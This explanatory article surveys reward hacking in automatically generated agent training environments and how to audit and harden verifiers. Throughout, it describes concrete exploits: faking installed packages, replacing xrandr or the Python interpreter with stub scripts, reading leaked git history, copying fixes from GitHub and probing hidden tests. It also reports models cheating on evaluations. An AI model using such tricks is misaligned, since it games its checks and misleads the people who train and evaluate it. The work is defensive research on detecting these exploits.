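# Detecting reward hacks and unintended solution paths in AI training environments

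## How training tasks are built automatically and how they can be passed without being solved

An AI agent here means a language model that works on a computer by typing commands, reading the output and editing files until it declares the job finished. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Each task comes as a *training environment*, which consists of a written instruction, a computer workspace and a *verifier*, the program that inspects the result and assigns the reward. Training requires thousands of these environments, far more than people can write by hand, so developers use other programs to build them, most of which are also language models.

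A verifier checks only part of what the instruction asks for, so a run can earn the reward without doing the intended task. Such a run is called a *reward hack*, and the mechanism that gets it past the verifier is an *exploit*. Reward hacks predate language models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the course.

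### One training step

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. Auditors can treat it as a source of attempts, each with some probability. In each training step, the policy makes several attempts at the same task, each in a fresh copy of the workspace, and the verifier scores them. An update rule then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

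*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,567 automatically built tasks for agents that work in a Linux terminal, and uses GRPO, an update rule that compares each attempt with the others on the same task. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task, and seven score 0 and one scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt is 0.875 above it and each failure is 0.125 below. Apart from some scaling and clipping, these differences determine how strongly the update makes each attempt more or less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on how the attempt succeeded, so if the task is too hard for the policy to solve honestly and the single success used an exploit, the exploit is the only behaviour this step makes more likely.

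When all attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Shen and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

r = (tests passed ÷ total tests) + 0.2 × [all tests passed]

The bracket equals 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a complete pass scores 1.2. With this reward, the share of tasks whose attempts differed enough to be useful rose from 49% to 86%.

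Some projects train by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its tasks, kept 3,321 successful runs and trained smaller open models to reproduce them. The verifier matters just as much here because it selects the training examples. If a run passed by using an exploit, the smaller models are trained to reproduce that too.

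### The parts of a task

One SETA task shows what a package contains. Language-model agents wrote it from a Stack Overflow question about converting a date string in Java, along with a few related questions. The instruction is to fix a Java program that reads an event log and writes monthly totals to report.txt. The workspace is a container, an isolated miniature Linux machine, containing Java, the log and the broken program. The program has two planted faults. Its date pattern does not match the log, and it numbers the months from zero. The *reference solution*, the known correct answer that ships with the task, is a script that repairs both faults. The verifier is a file of tests.

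Auditors also need to know which files reach the verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate component called the output specification, which lists the paths transferred from the agent's workspace to the place where grading happens. The tasks the paper started from had no output specification. Their tests ran in the workspace the agent had just used, so in effect the agent submitted everything in it, including the tools the tests relied on.

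Shen and colleagues print five tests from the Java task. They check that report.txt has five lines, that no month has the number 00, that April 2011 shows three events, that the totals add up to ten and that each line has the right format. All five read only the report, and none compiles or runs the program, although the instruction lists a clean run among its acceptance criteria. An agent that counted the ten log entries itself and typed out the report would pass all five without fixing the Java code. Under partial credit, five correctly formatted lines with valid months but invented totals would pass three of these five tests and score 0.6.

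### Three ways of building tasks in bulk

The oldest of the three routes is to build tasks from the history of real software. Projects on GitHub record each change as a commit, and contributors usually submit changes as pull requests, which often cite an issue (a bug report or feature request). *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents 2,438 tasks built from pull requests in 11 Python projects and modeled on SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind in which a language model splits each merged change into the code fix and the test changes. The pipeline discards pull requests that have no tests. The repository as it stood before the fix becomes the workspace, the issue becomes the instruction, the fix becomes the reference solution, and the tests go into the verifier.

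This method relies on *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the broken code and pass once the reference fix is applied. *MEnvAgent* (2026) first runs the tests with only the test changes applied and requires a failure, then adds the fix and requires a pass. It discards the task if either result is wrong. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, and are used to catch attempts that repair the bug by breaking something else. Jain and colleagues use existing regression tests in a similar way to choose among candidate patches, keeping those that preserve the most of the old behaviour. During training, the reward comes from re-running these tests. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model trained partly on such tasks, describes running the repository's test suite after the agent submits to check whether the correct tests have gone from failing to passing.

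Few pull requests have both a good issue and good tests, so later pipelines loosened this requirement. Jain and colleagues built more than 8,100 tasks from bare commits. Their pipeline generates tests if a commit has none, and a language model writes any missing issue, with the fail-to-pass tests in its prompt to keep the description specific. They trained one model on 400 runs from tasks with real issues and another on 400 runs from tasks with synthetic issues. The first solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, and the second solved 27.8%. This is decent evidence that generated issues work as well as real ones for training, but it has little bearing on how often the tests accept a wrong patch. In SWE-Universe, the building agent also writes the verifier script, and it may write a new test if the original tests are awkward to run.

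Bug injection reverses the process by starting with working code and breaking it. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) take a project whose tests mostly pass and alter its code mechanically (by removing a loop or changing an operator, for example), undo an old pull request, or have a language model rewrite a function. They also combine several of these bugs. They then run the project's own tests and keep a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. A language model writes the bug report from the damaged code, one failing test and the test output. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for roughly $1,360. About half of the candidate bugs survived. They dropped the rest because the bugs did no real harm or because no test covered the damaged code. The second reason should interest an auditor, since the verifiers of the surviving tasks have the same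 gaps in test coverage. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) extends this approach with a model trained to insert bugs, using real fixes in reverse as examples.

Terminal tasks have no equivalent of the pull request, because nobody publishes a record of a misconfigured web server together with tests that fail until someone repairs it. Shen and colleagues therefore generate the whole package. One agent drafts a scenario from sources such as Ask Ubuntu and Stack Overflow questions, data-science notebooks and lists of shell commands, and a second agent writes the workspace, instruction, reference solution and tests. They made 3,255 tasks this way and another 1,312 by altering existing tasks to be harder, easier or about a different technology. For every task, no test may pass on an untouched workspace, and all must pass after the reference solution has run. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) instead starts from recordings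 of past agent runs, reconstructs the workspaces those agents used and writes new tasks inside them.

### Why the checks come out weak

A verifier can pass a wrong result (a *false accept*, often called a false positive in papers) or fail a correct one (a *false reject*, often called a false negative). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) points out that both errors corrupt training, because false accepts reinforce incorrect behaviour and false rejects penalise correct behaviour.

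All three routes validate a verifier on two inputs, the broken starting state and the reference solution. An agent in training produces thousands of other end states, and the builder has tested none of them. In mined tasks, the tests come from a maintainer who had one particular bug in mind. A maintainer who fixes a crash on empty input, for example, will typically add a test with an empty input. Any patch that handles that input passes, regardless of how it handles inputs the tests don't cover. This was a reasonable way to test when the tests only had to check the maintainer's own patch and colleagues were going to read it.

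In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that change a program's behavior but still pass its tests. It produced at least one such patch for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks. The exact rates should not carry much weight, because the samples are small, the study has a single author, and all 14 SWE-bench cases come from two projects, astropy and django. But SWE-bench Verified had already been through human review, so unreviewed training sets probably aren't much better.

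Real tests can also fail to match the instruction. The Qwen Team, which uses the SWE-Universe pipeline, acknowledges that tests can fail before the fix and pass after it without matching the task. In the tasks it reviewed, some instructions depended on private Slack discussions, some tests checked functionality unrelated to the request, and others required a typo in the output.

In generated tasks, a single model often writes both the tests and the reference solution, so the two share its assumptions. Shen and colleagues describe a task that asks for a script to archive a set of folders and write a report in JSON, a structured text format. The instruction describes the report's contents in ordinary prose, but the tests require exact wording that the instruction never gives, such as the status "ok" for each entry. In five independent runs, GPT-5.4 wrote "success" or "archived" instead and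 made similarly sensible choices elsewhere, and every run failed the same two tests. The reference solution passed because the model that wrote it had also chosen "ok". Asking that model to review its own instruction for ambiguity did not help.

To catch such false rejects, Shen and colleagues added a judge, a language model that had no part in building the task and reads the records of the failed runs. It removed 94 tasks, around 2%. But the judge reviews only tasks that every run failed, so it never examines verifiers that are too easy to satisfy, because those produce passes.

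### A virtual display and four kinds of result

In SETA task 1219, a server with no monitor automatically runs browser tests that need to take screenshots at 1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600. The agent has to install and configure a dummy display driver for X11, the windowing system on many Linux machines, so that the xrandr command lists all three resolutions for display number 99.

Zeng and colleagues came across this task while attacking 1,860 terminal tasks with three language models, which they had told to look for shortcuts without showing them the verifier's code. The models found three ways to pass. In one, the agent built empty software packages with the names of the required driver and utilities, and the package manager listed them as installed. In another, it started a do-nothing process with the command line of a display server and wrote the marker files that made the startup script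 appear to have succeeded. In the last, it replaced xrandr with a short script that prints the three resolutions. Each exploit fakes a different trace of a working display, so blocking one leaves the others open. A verifier that used its own tools to open a browser on display 99 and measure the screenshots should catch all of them, but that fix applies only to this task. In *Terminal Wrench*, a published collection of such runs, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their exploits in general, which are harder to patch because they depend on the individual task and not on the shared grading software.

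A run on task 1219 that earns the reward can have come about in four ways, and an auditor has to tell them apart.

The agent may have solved the task as intended, by installing the driver package, configuring the three modes and starting the display.

It may also have found a legitimate route that the designer did not foresee, such as compiling the driver from source code. The display would work and the instruction would be satisfied, but a verifier that checks the package manager's records for the driver would find nothing and return a false reject. Zeng and colleagues encountered this problem in an image-classification task. After they tightened the list of files that reach the verifier, all 11 known solutions still passed, but a new solver's correct program failed because it relied on a file missing from the list.

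A check can also accept an honest mistake. An agent might start the display by hand but make an error in the startup script. The check passes because xrandr lists three resolutions at grading time, but the server has no display after the next reboot.

The fake packages, the fake process and the fake xrandr are hacks, but the verifier gives them the same reward as the faulty startup script, and all of them count as false accepts. The Qwen Team distinguish reward hacks, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness, from ordinary false accepts, which arise passively from gaps in the tests. The two need different repairs. A further test that restarts the server would expose the faulty script, but querying the fake xrandr about more resolutions would achieve very little, because the agent controls its output.

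The rubric that Zeng and colleagues wrote for their judge bases the label on what the agent did, regardless of what the prompt told it to do. A run that completes the task in the normal way is therefore legitimate even when the prompt asked for cheating.

Some runs are still hard to classify. In another task from the same audit, the agent was supposed to fix a shell script containing syntax that works in bash, the most common Linux shell, but not in dash, a smaller one. It left the syntax alone and added a few words that restart the script under bash. The verifier checked only the output and exit code, and both were correct. This fix is defensible, since system administrators do the same thing and anyone who calls the script on that machine gets what they wanted. But the script still does not work in dash, and it fails on a machine without bash. Zeng and colleagues list the run among cases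 where the check does not match the requirement, though it could plausibly go in their rubric's class for rewarded shortcuts that do not clearly exploit the verifier. The classification depends on the wording of the instruction. If the instruction was only to produce a script that gives the right output when called, the agent did so. But the instruction seems to have been to write syntax that dash can run, in which case the agent did not do the task, and a verifier running in a container without bash would have detected the failure.

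Coding tasks raise a different problem when an agent finds the project's original fix online and pastes it in. The resulting code is correct, so accepting it is not a false accept as defined above, and no test of the finished code could detect the copying. The Qwen Team still counts this as reward hacking because the agent retrieved the answer and did no debugging. The evidence is in the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's actions and outputs during the run, which a verifier that grades only the final files does not examine.

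## How an agent seeking reward differs from ordinary faulty code

Every test suite checks a program on only a few inputs. This works reasonably well for software that people write, and testing theorists of the 1970s explained why with two assumptions about the mistakes programmers make. Neither assumption holds reliably for a policy in training.

### What testing assumes about faulty programs

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, consider a program P, the function f that it should compute and a finite set D of test inputs. Ideally, a tester would choose D so that:

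if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P = f

No finite D can guarantee this for every possible P when the inputs are unlimited, because a program can always store the right answers for the inputs in D and return nonsense for all others. Budd and colleagues therefore require the guarantee only for programs that are not "pathological", by which they mean programs written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that such a program, if wrong, is "close" to being right. This excludes the program with the stored answers and leaves slips such as a month number that is off by one.

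In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed a *coupling effect*, in which tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones. For example, a test that compares monthly totals with the correct ones catches a program that numbers the months from zero, and will usually catch one that also misreads the dates. The two assumptions justify mutation testing, in which testers plant small faults in a correct program and count how many the tests catch.

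### Why they fail for a policy in training

Training makes an attempt more likely when the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is close to correct, so programs with stored answers can become common. Rajan found examples in successful runs from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model that Yang and colleagues trained on their SWE-smith tasks. One patch recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table that the agent had written. Another contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks.

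An agent can find such programs without seeing the verifier's code, since repeated rewards are enough, as Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers and for tool calls (structured requests to other software), then drew answers from a fixed pool until a wrong one passed. This took at most two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. These verifiers accepted more than 80% of wrong answers, so the speed has little bearing on better ones. A more informative test used a simple search that kept and varied the high-scoring answers. It reached an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty arithmetic verifier, but a stricter verifier accepted only 15.4% of the same answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, both figures were about 76%.

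The coupling effect fails for a different reason. It relates small faults in a program to large faults in the same program, but an agent with a command line can leave the program alone and interfere with the grading. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) demonstrated this on a widely used coding benchmark that originally ran its tests in the agent's own workspace. A scripted agent earned full marks without editing any source file, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints a passing result. Better test inputs would not have helped, because the tests never ran. Real models did similar things. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a software library, they sometimes forged one outside the patch they submitted.

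### The arithmetic of rare bypasses

Suppose an auditor collects 300 ordinary wrong solutions to a task and the verifier rejects them all. If the verifier accepted 1% of such solutions, the chance of 300 rejections in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the false-accept rate for such solutions is below about 1%.

The bound applies only to solutions from the same source as the 300. If the auditor made those 300 by planting faults in the reference solution, none of them replaced the Python interpreter, so the bound does not cover attempts that do.

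Sampling attempts from the policy itself would avoid this problem, but 300 is too few. Suppose the policy uses some bypass in 0.1% of its attempts. The chance of seeing none in 300 attempts is 0.999^300, or 74%, so the auditor will most likely miss it. A training run makes far more attempts. At eight attempts per task, one pass through 1,000 tasks produces 8,000. If the bypass is equally available on all of them, perhaps because they share grading software, the chance that it appears at least once is:

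1 − 0.999^8000 ≈ 99.97%

On average it would appear eight times. An auditor would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

Training then reinforces whatever earned the reward. In a rough model where each training step raises the odds that the agent uses a bypass by 10%, a bypass that starts in 0.1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 72 steps. One that starts ten times rarer takes about 24 steps more. Real growth is less regular, partly because a step cannot reinforce a bypass that did not occur in any of its attempts.

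### When a rare behaviour takes over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that measure this growth in a small model. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning, trained the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps on short writing tasks, with a batch size of 128. The reward was:

reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

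The visible part of the reward scores the stated task. The hidden part is a bonus with weight w, equal to 1 if the text contains a secret word and 0 otherwise. The instructions never mention the word or the bonus. Using the word stands in for a hack, so nobody has to judge whether a hack occurred.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and each run rewarded a different word.

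| Secret word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a hack safe. The data support a weaker claim, since even the rarest word started out in about one story in 600, and it took more than twice as long to spread as "copper". Much of that delay was probably spent waiting for the word to appear, because at 0.16% a batch of 128 stories contains it only about once every five steps. The lowest starting rates also look like rough estimates, because they match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. Still, 100 steps were enough to put "Tuesday" in nearly half of the forest stories, where it has no natural place.

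Task difficulty also affected how quickly the model learned the hack. In other runs the model wrote about exercise under nine formal rules, such as using no commas and exactly five sentences, and the secret word was "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and half its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, it had full visible reward from the start and reached the same point at step 47. With partial credit for all nine rules it took 58 steps, and with partial credit for seven it took 77. Prime Intellect attributes this pattern to how the update works. When a task is trivial or hopeless, honest attempts all score the same, so only the hack makes some attempts score higher than others.

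Forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains, was meant to block the hack but made it take over more readily, apparently because the ban made the honest task harder. A system message telling the model not to write about metals also sped up the hack, from 64 steps to 41, and from 66 to 53 in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama. A message permitting the model to optimise for any scoring pattern sped up the hack in the smaller model, but the larger one never hacked within 100 steps. Because these results are inconsistent, the prompt findings are best treated as tentative.

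In this setup, the secret word earns a bonus on top of the reward for honest work, whereas in most training environments a bypass earns the same reward as an honest solution. A bypass therefore has no advantage on a task where every attempt passes, and the tasks that the policy rarely solves are the most vulnerable to it.

### What capable models have done

Larger models find bypasses without a planted bonus. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) cite this figure as a reason for their audit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Although o3 is now an old model, newer models still reward-hack.

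The best-documented bypass of this period comes from SWE-bench. Its workspaces include the project's git history, a record of every change to the code. Some of these histories continued past the task's starting point and contained the fix, so agents could look it up. Dan and colleagues note that the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, designed as a successor. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, reports that all four agentic benchmarks it used could be bypassed through leaked history or web searches for the solution.

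The leak affects training as well as benchmark scores. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on uncleaned SWE-bench workspaces, during which the model Qwen3-32B tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits. Xiaomi's team counted commands in the trajectories that suggested this behaviour, such as one that lists commits from every branch. The count measures attempts to look, some of which may have been innocent. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour in its own training runs, and a variant in which the model copied the missing function from a leftover build folder.

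Cleaning the history doesn't stop an agent from finding the solution elsewhere. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that once the local copy was clean, the next exploit was to find the project and its solution on GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked the site, it still passed 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the passes depended on copying. The model could evidently solve the other two thirds itself and copied anyway, so this exploit can also occur on tasks within a policy's ability.

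Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

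Counting these cheating runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, so cheating must have been especially common on them. That fits Prime Intellect's finding that hacks become dominant when a model can't solve the task honestly.

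### How much the attacker should know

An auditor who uses a model to attack a task must decide how much to tell it. Zhong and colleagues use three levels of knowledge:

- A *blind* attacker has the instruction, the workspace and an order to look for shortcuts, but no hints about what might work.
- A *hinted* attacker also has a description of a known exploit and tries to reproduce it.
- A *verifier-aware* attacker can read the verifier's source code.

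The policy gets thousands of attempts with feedback, while an auditor can rarely make more than a few dozen per task. Reading the verifier's source code makes up for some of the missing attempts, although a blind attack seems the most realistic because the policy normally cannot read the verifier during training. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. Its score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program, so an agent can raise it by slowing down the reference. None of 49 blind attempts at one task did this, while attackers with access to the verifier did it twice. A policy with enough attempts could still stumble on this exploit, since it doesn't strictly require the source code. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed to learn about hidden tests, which is another reason not to rely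 on secrecy.

Rajan's revised audit shows how much the number of exploitable tasks found depends on the attacker. After comparing Claude Sonnet 4's passing patches with the original fixes, Rajan cut the number of exploitable SWE-bench Verified tasks from 14 to 11 of 49 (22.4%), because the other three had passed only with the original fix. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs. The prompt included the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the original fix. Without the lines from the fix, the average fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the passing patches were correct fixes.

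An audit meant to find and repair flaws should therefore assume that the attacker can see the whole verifier. The resulting attack success rates will overstate how often a policy would find the same exploits, and blind attacks estimate that better. Hinted attacks are most useful for checking that a verifier resists previously reported exploits.

### Honest mistakes

Many false accepts involve no cheating. Rajan ran 873 of the patches from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference fix on an input that the bug report describes. A language model judged 60 of these, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes and most of the others to be harmless. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more. No person labelled any of them, so the true rate is uncertain. Similar checks on R2E-Gym's training data gave 5.4%.

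Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate hacks, including the patch with the table of answers. Others look careless. One loads only 400 of a project's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into tokens. Another, from the R2E-Gym data, sets a cookie for every subdomain when the user has chosen the option that should prevent this.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) also found that project maintainers who reviewed passing patches from SWE-bench Verified runs would not merge many of them. This is weaker evidence of false accepts, since maintainers also turn down working code for reasons such as style.

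Intent may affect what else a model learns. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking in production coding environments generalised to broader misalignment, and honest mistakes presumably carry less of that risk. But a careless patch that passes gets the same reinforcement as a hack. Prime Intellect's model was not trying to exploit the reward when it first wrote "Tuesday" in a forest story, yet the word still became more common during training. Other mistakes can become more common in the same way if the verifier accepts them every time, whereas random grading errors favour no particular behaviour. An auditor who removed only the deliberate hacks from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data would have left in the patch with the missing lexers for the model to imitate.

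## Choosing what the verifier should check

A verifier can reject a careless patch only if it has some source of information about what a correct result looks like. Testers call this source an *oracle* and the difficulty of finding a good one the *oracle problem*. The problem is most obvious for programs whose correct output nobody knows yet, such as simulations, but it affects any task with instructions in plain English.

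In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (no false accepts) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (no false rejects). They note that an oracle cannot in general be both, so choosing what a verifier checks also means choosing which errors to tolerate.

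### The requested change and everything else

Suppose the workspace contains a customer database, and the instruction is to change the email address of customer 117 to ana@example.org. The *postcondition* is that the requested change happened:

email_after(117) = "ana@example.org"

The *frame condition* is that nothing else changed:

value_after(r, c) = value_before(r, c) for every customer r and column c except (117, email)

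The frame condition also requires that the run added and removed no customers.

If an agent doesn't restrict its update command to customer 117, it will overwrite every customer's address with Ana's. The postcondition still holds, so a verifier that checks nothing else gives full reward. Similarly, a verifier that checks only whether a bill was paid will pass an agent that paid it twice.

To check the frame condition, the verifier needs a copy of the database from before the run, stored where the agent can't edit it. The condition also needs exceptions. For example, if the database automatically records when each row last changed, the condition as written rejects every correct solution. A builder can find these exceptions by running the reference solution and listing what changed, but some of the changes will be side effects of that particular solution, such as a backup file it left behind.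 The condition shouldn't cover the whole disk, because ordinary work leaves temporary files and a command history.

In coding tasks mined from GitHub, fail-to-pass tests play the part of the postcondition. Pass-to-pass tests are the frame condition, though only for behaviour that somebody has written a test for. Barr and colleagues give a rule for changed requirements that suggests a wider check:

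new oracle(x) = oracle for the change, if the change concerns input x; old oracle(x) otherwise

A verifier can use the original program to check that a bug fix leaves other behavior unchanged. It generates inputs unrelated to the bug report, runs the original and modified programs on them, and requires identical output. For example, a fix for a crash on empty input should not alter the output for ordinary text. The builder has to choose these inputs carefully, because a good fix may also correct the output for input that contains only spaces.

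### What each source gets wrong

The table lists the main sources a verifier can draw on and the errors to expect from each.

| Source | Wrong results it may accept | Correct results it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Programs that fail on other inputs or store the expected answers | Solutions with different names or wording |
| Reference implementation | Programs that share its mistakes | Different but equally valid outputs |
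| Properties that hold for any input | Wrong outputs that happen to satisfy them | Outputs for inputs where the property does not really hold |
| Final state | Faked evidence, and damage outside the part inspected | Unforeseen solutions that leave a different state |
| Process checks | Approved steps that lead to a wrong result | Unforeseen routes, and innocent steps that look suspicious |
| Judge with a rubric | Answers that resemble what the criteria describe | Correct content that the judge does not recognise |

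In the SETA task with the Java program that counts logged events by month, the verifier could generate a new log after the agent has finished and compare the program's report with that of the reference solution, so that typed-in totals would fail. Barr and colleagues call a second, independently written version of a program a *pseudo-oracle*. If the reference solution is based on a misreading of the instruction, the verifier will pass an agent that misread it the same way and fail one that followed it correctly.

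Properties are useful when nobody has a reference implementation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know sin(12), but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program's answers for 12 and π − 12 should agree up to rounding. A rule that links a program's outputs for different inputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. In the Java task, appending a copy of the log to itself should double every monthly total.

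Storing answers doesn't help a program pass such checks, because the verifier can choose new inputs each time. But a program that always returns 0 passes the sine check, and a Java program that wrongly numbers the months from zero still doubles its totals. Comparing a few outputs with exact answers would catch both errors.

A property can also be wrong. Segura and colleagues suggest that the shortest path between two points should be the same length in both directions, but this doesn't hold on a map with one-way streets. Tools such as Daikon infer likely properties from a program's behaviour, but people are poor at filtering out the incorrect ones. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect properties that Daikon had inferred from Java programs.

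For configuration work, the verifier can inspect the state the agent leaves behind. The virtual-display task showed that an agent can easily fake the records of a working system, so the verifier does better to use the system as its owner would.

### Tests that reject correct work

Making tests stricter to keep out reward hacks can increase false rejects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how common false rejects already were in a benchmark with unusually careful human review. Three experts had examined each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI selected 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

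They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that correct solutions need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI picked problems that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the 500 were faulty. The sample also provides little evidence about false accepts, since a model would probably pass a problem with lax tests consistently.

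One faulty problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code and was ignoring type hints. The original developer's fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, so a solution without a function of that name fails even if its diagrams are correct. A better verifier would run pyreverse on the example in the issue and look for the type in the output. It would have to accept several spellings, because the issue describes the expected output only as "something like" a given line. In another problem, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

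When tests require something that the task description does not ask for, an agent can pass them if it remembers the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. Using a test like this as a training reward favours recall over debugging.

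OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. In one review, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In another, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, counting the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

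The faults in SWE-Bench Pro caused both kinds of error. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading prompts cause correct work to fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. Automated reviewers may therefore overlook many lax verifiers.

The Qwen Team also uses a language model to review tasks before training. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the model was better at recognising unclear instructions than tests that didn't match the instruction. Poor tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved, so a builder shouldn't assume that an unsolved task is merely hard.

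### Judges and rubrics

For some results, such as a medical explanation, no program can test most of what matters. Developers then use a language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and if all the weights are positive:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers without affecting the training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge,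 this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion, for claims that the answer never stated, or for material that was only roughly on topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Criteria that each require one specific statement should make these errors less likely.

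A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred those of the model trained with the strong judge for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric weighting was the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% covered errors or content to avoid. The rubrics therefore checked almost entirely postconditions and hardly any frame conditions, and the policy could gain by adding material while losing little if the additions were wrong. The evidence is correlational, with only one training run per configuration. The panel also consists of models, although it agreed with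 human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

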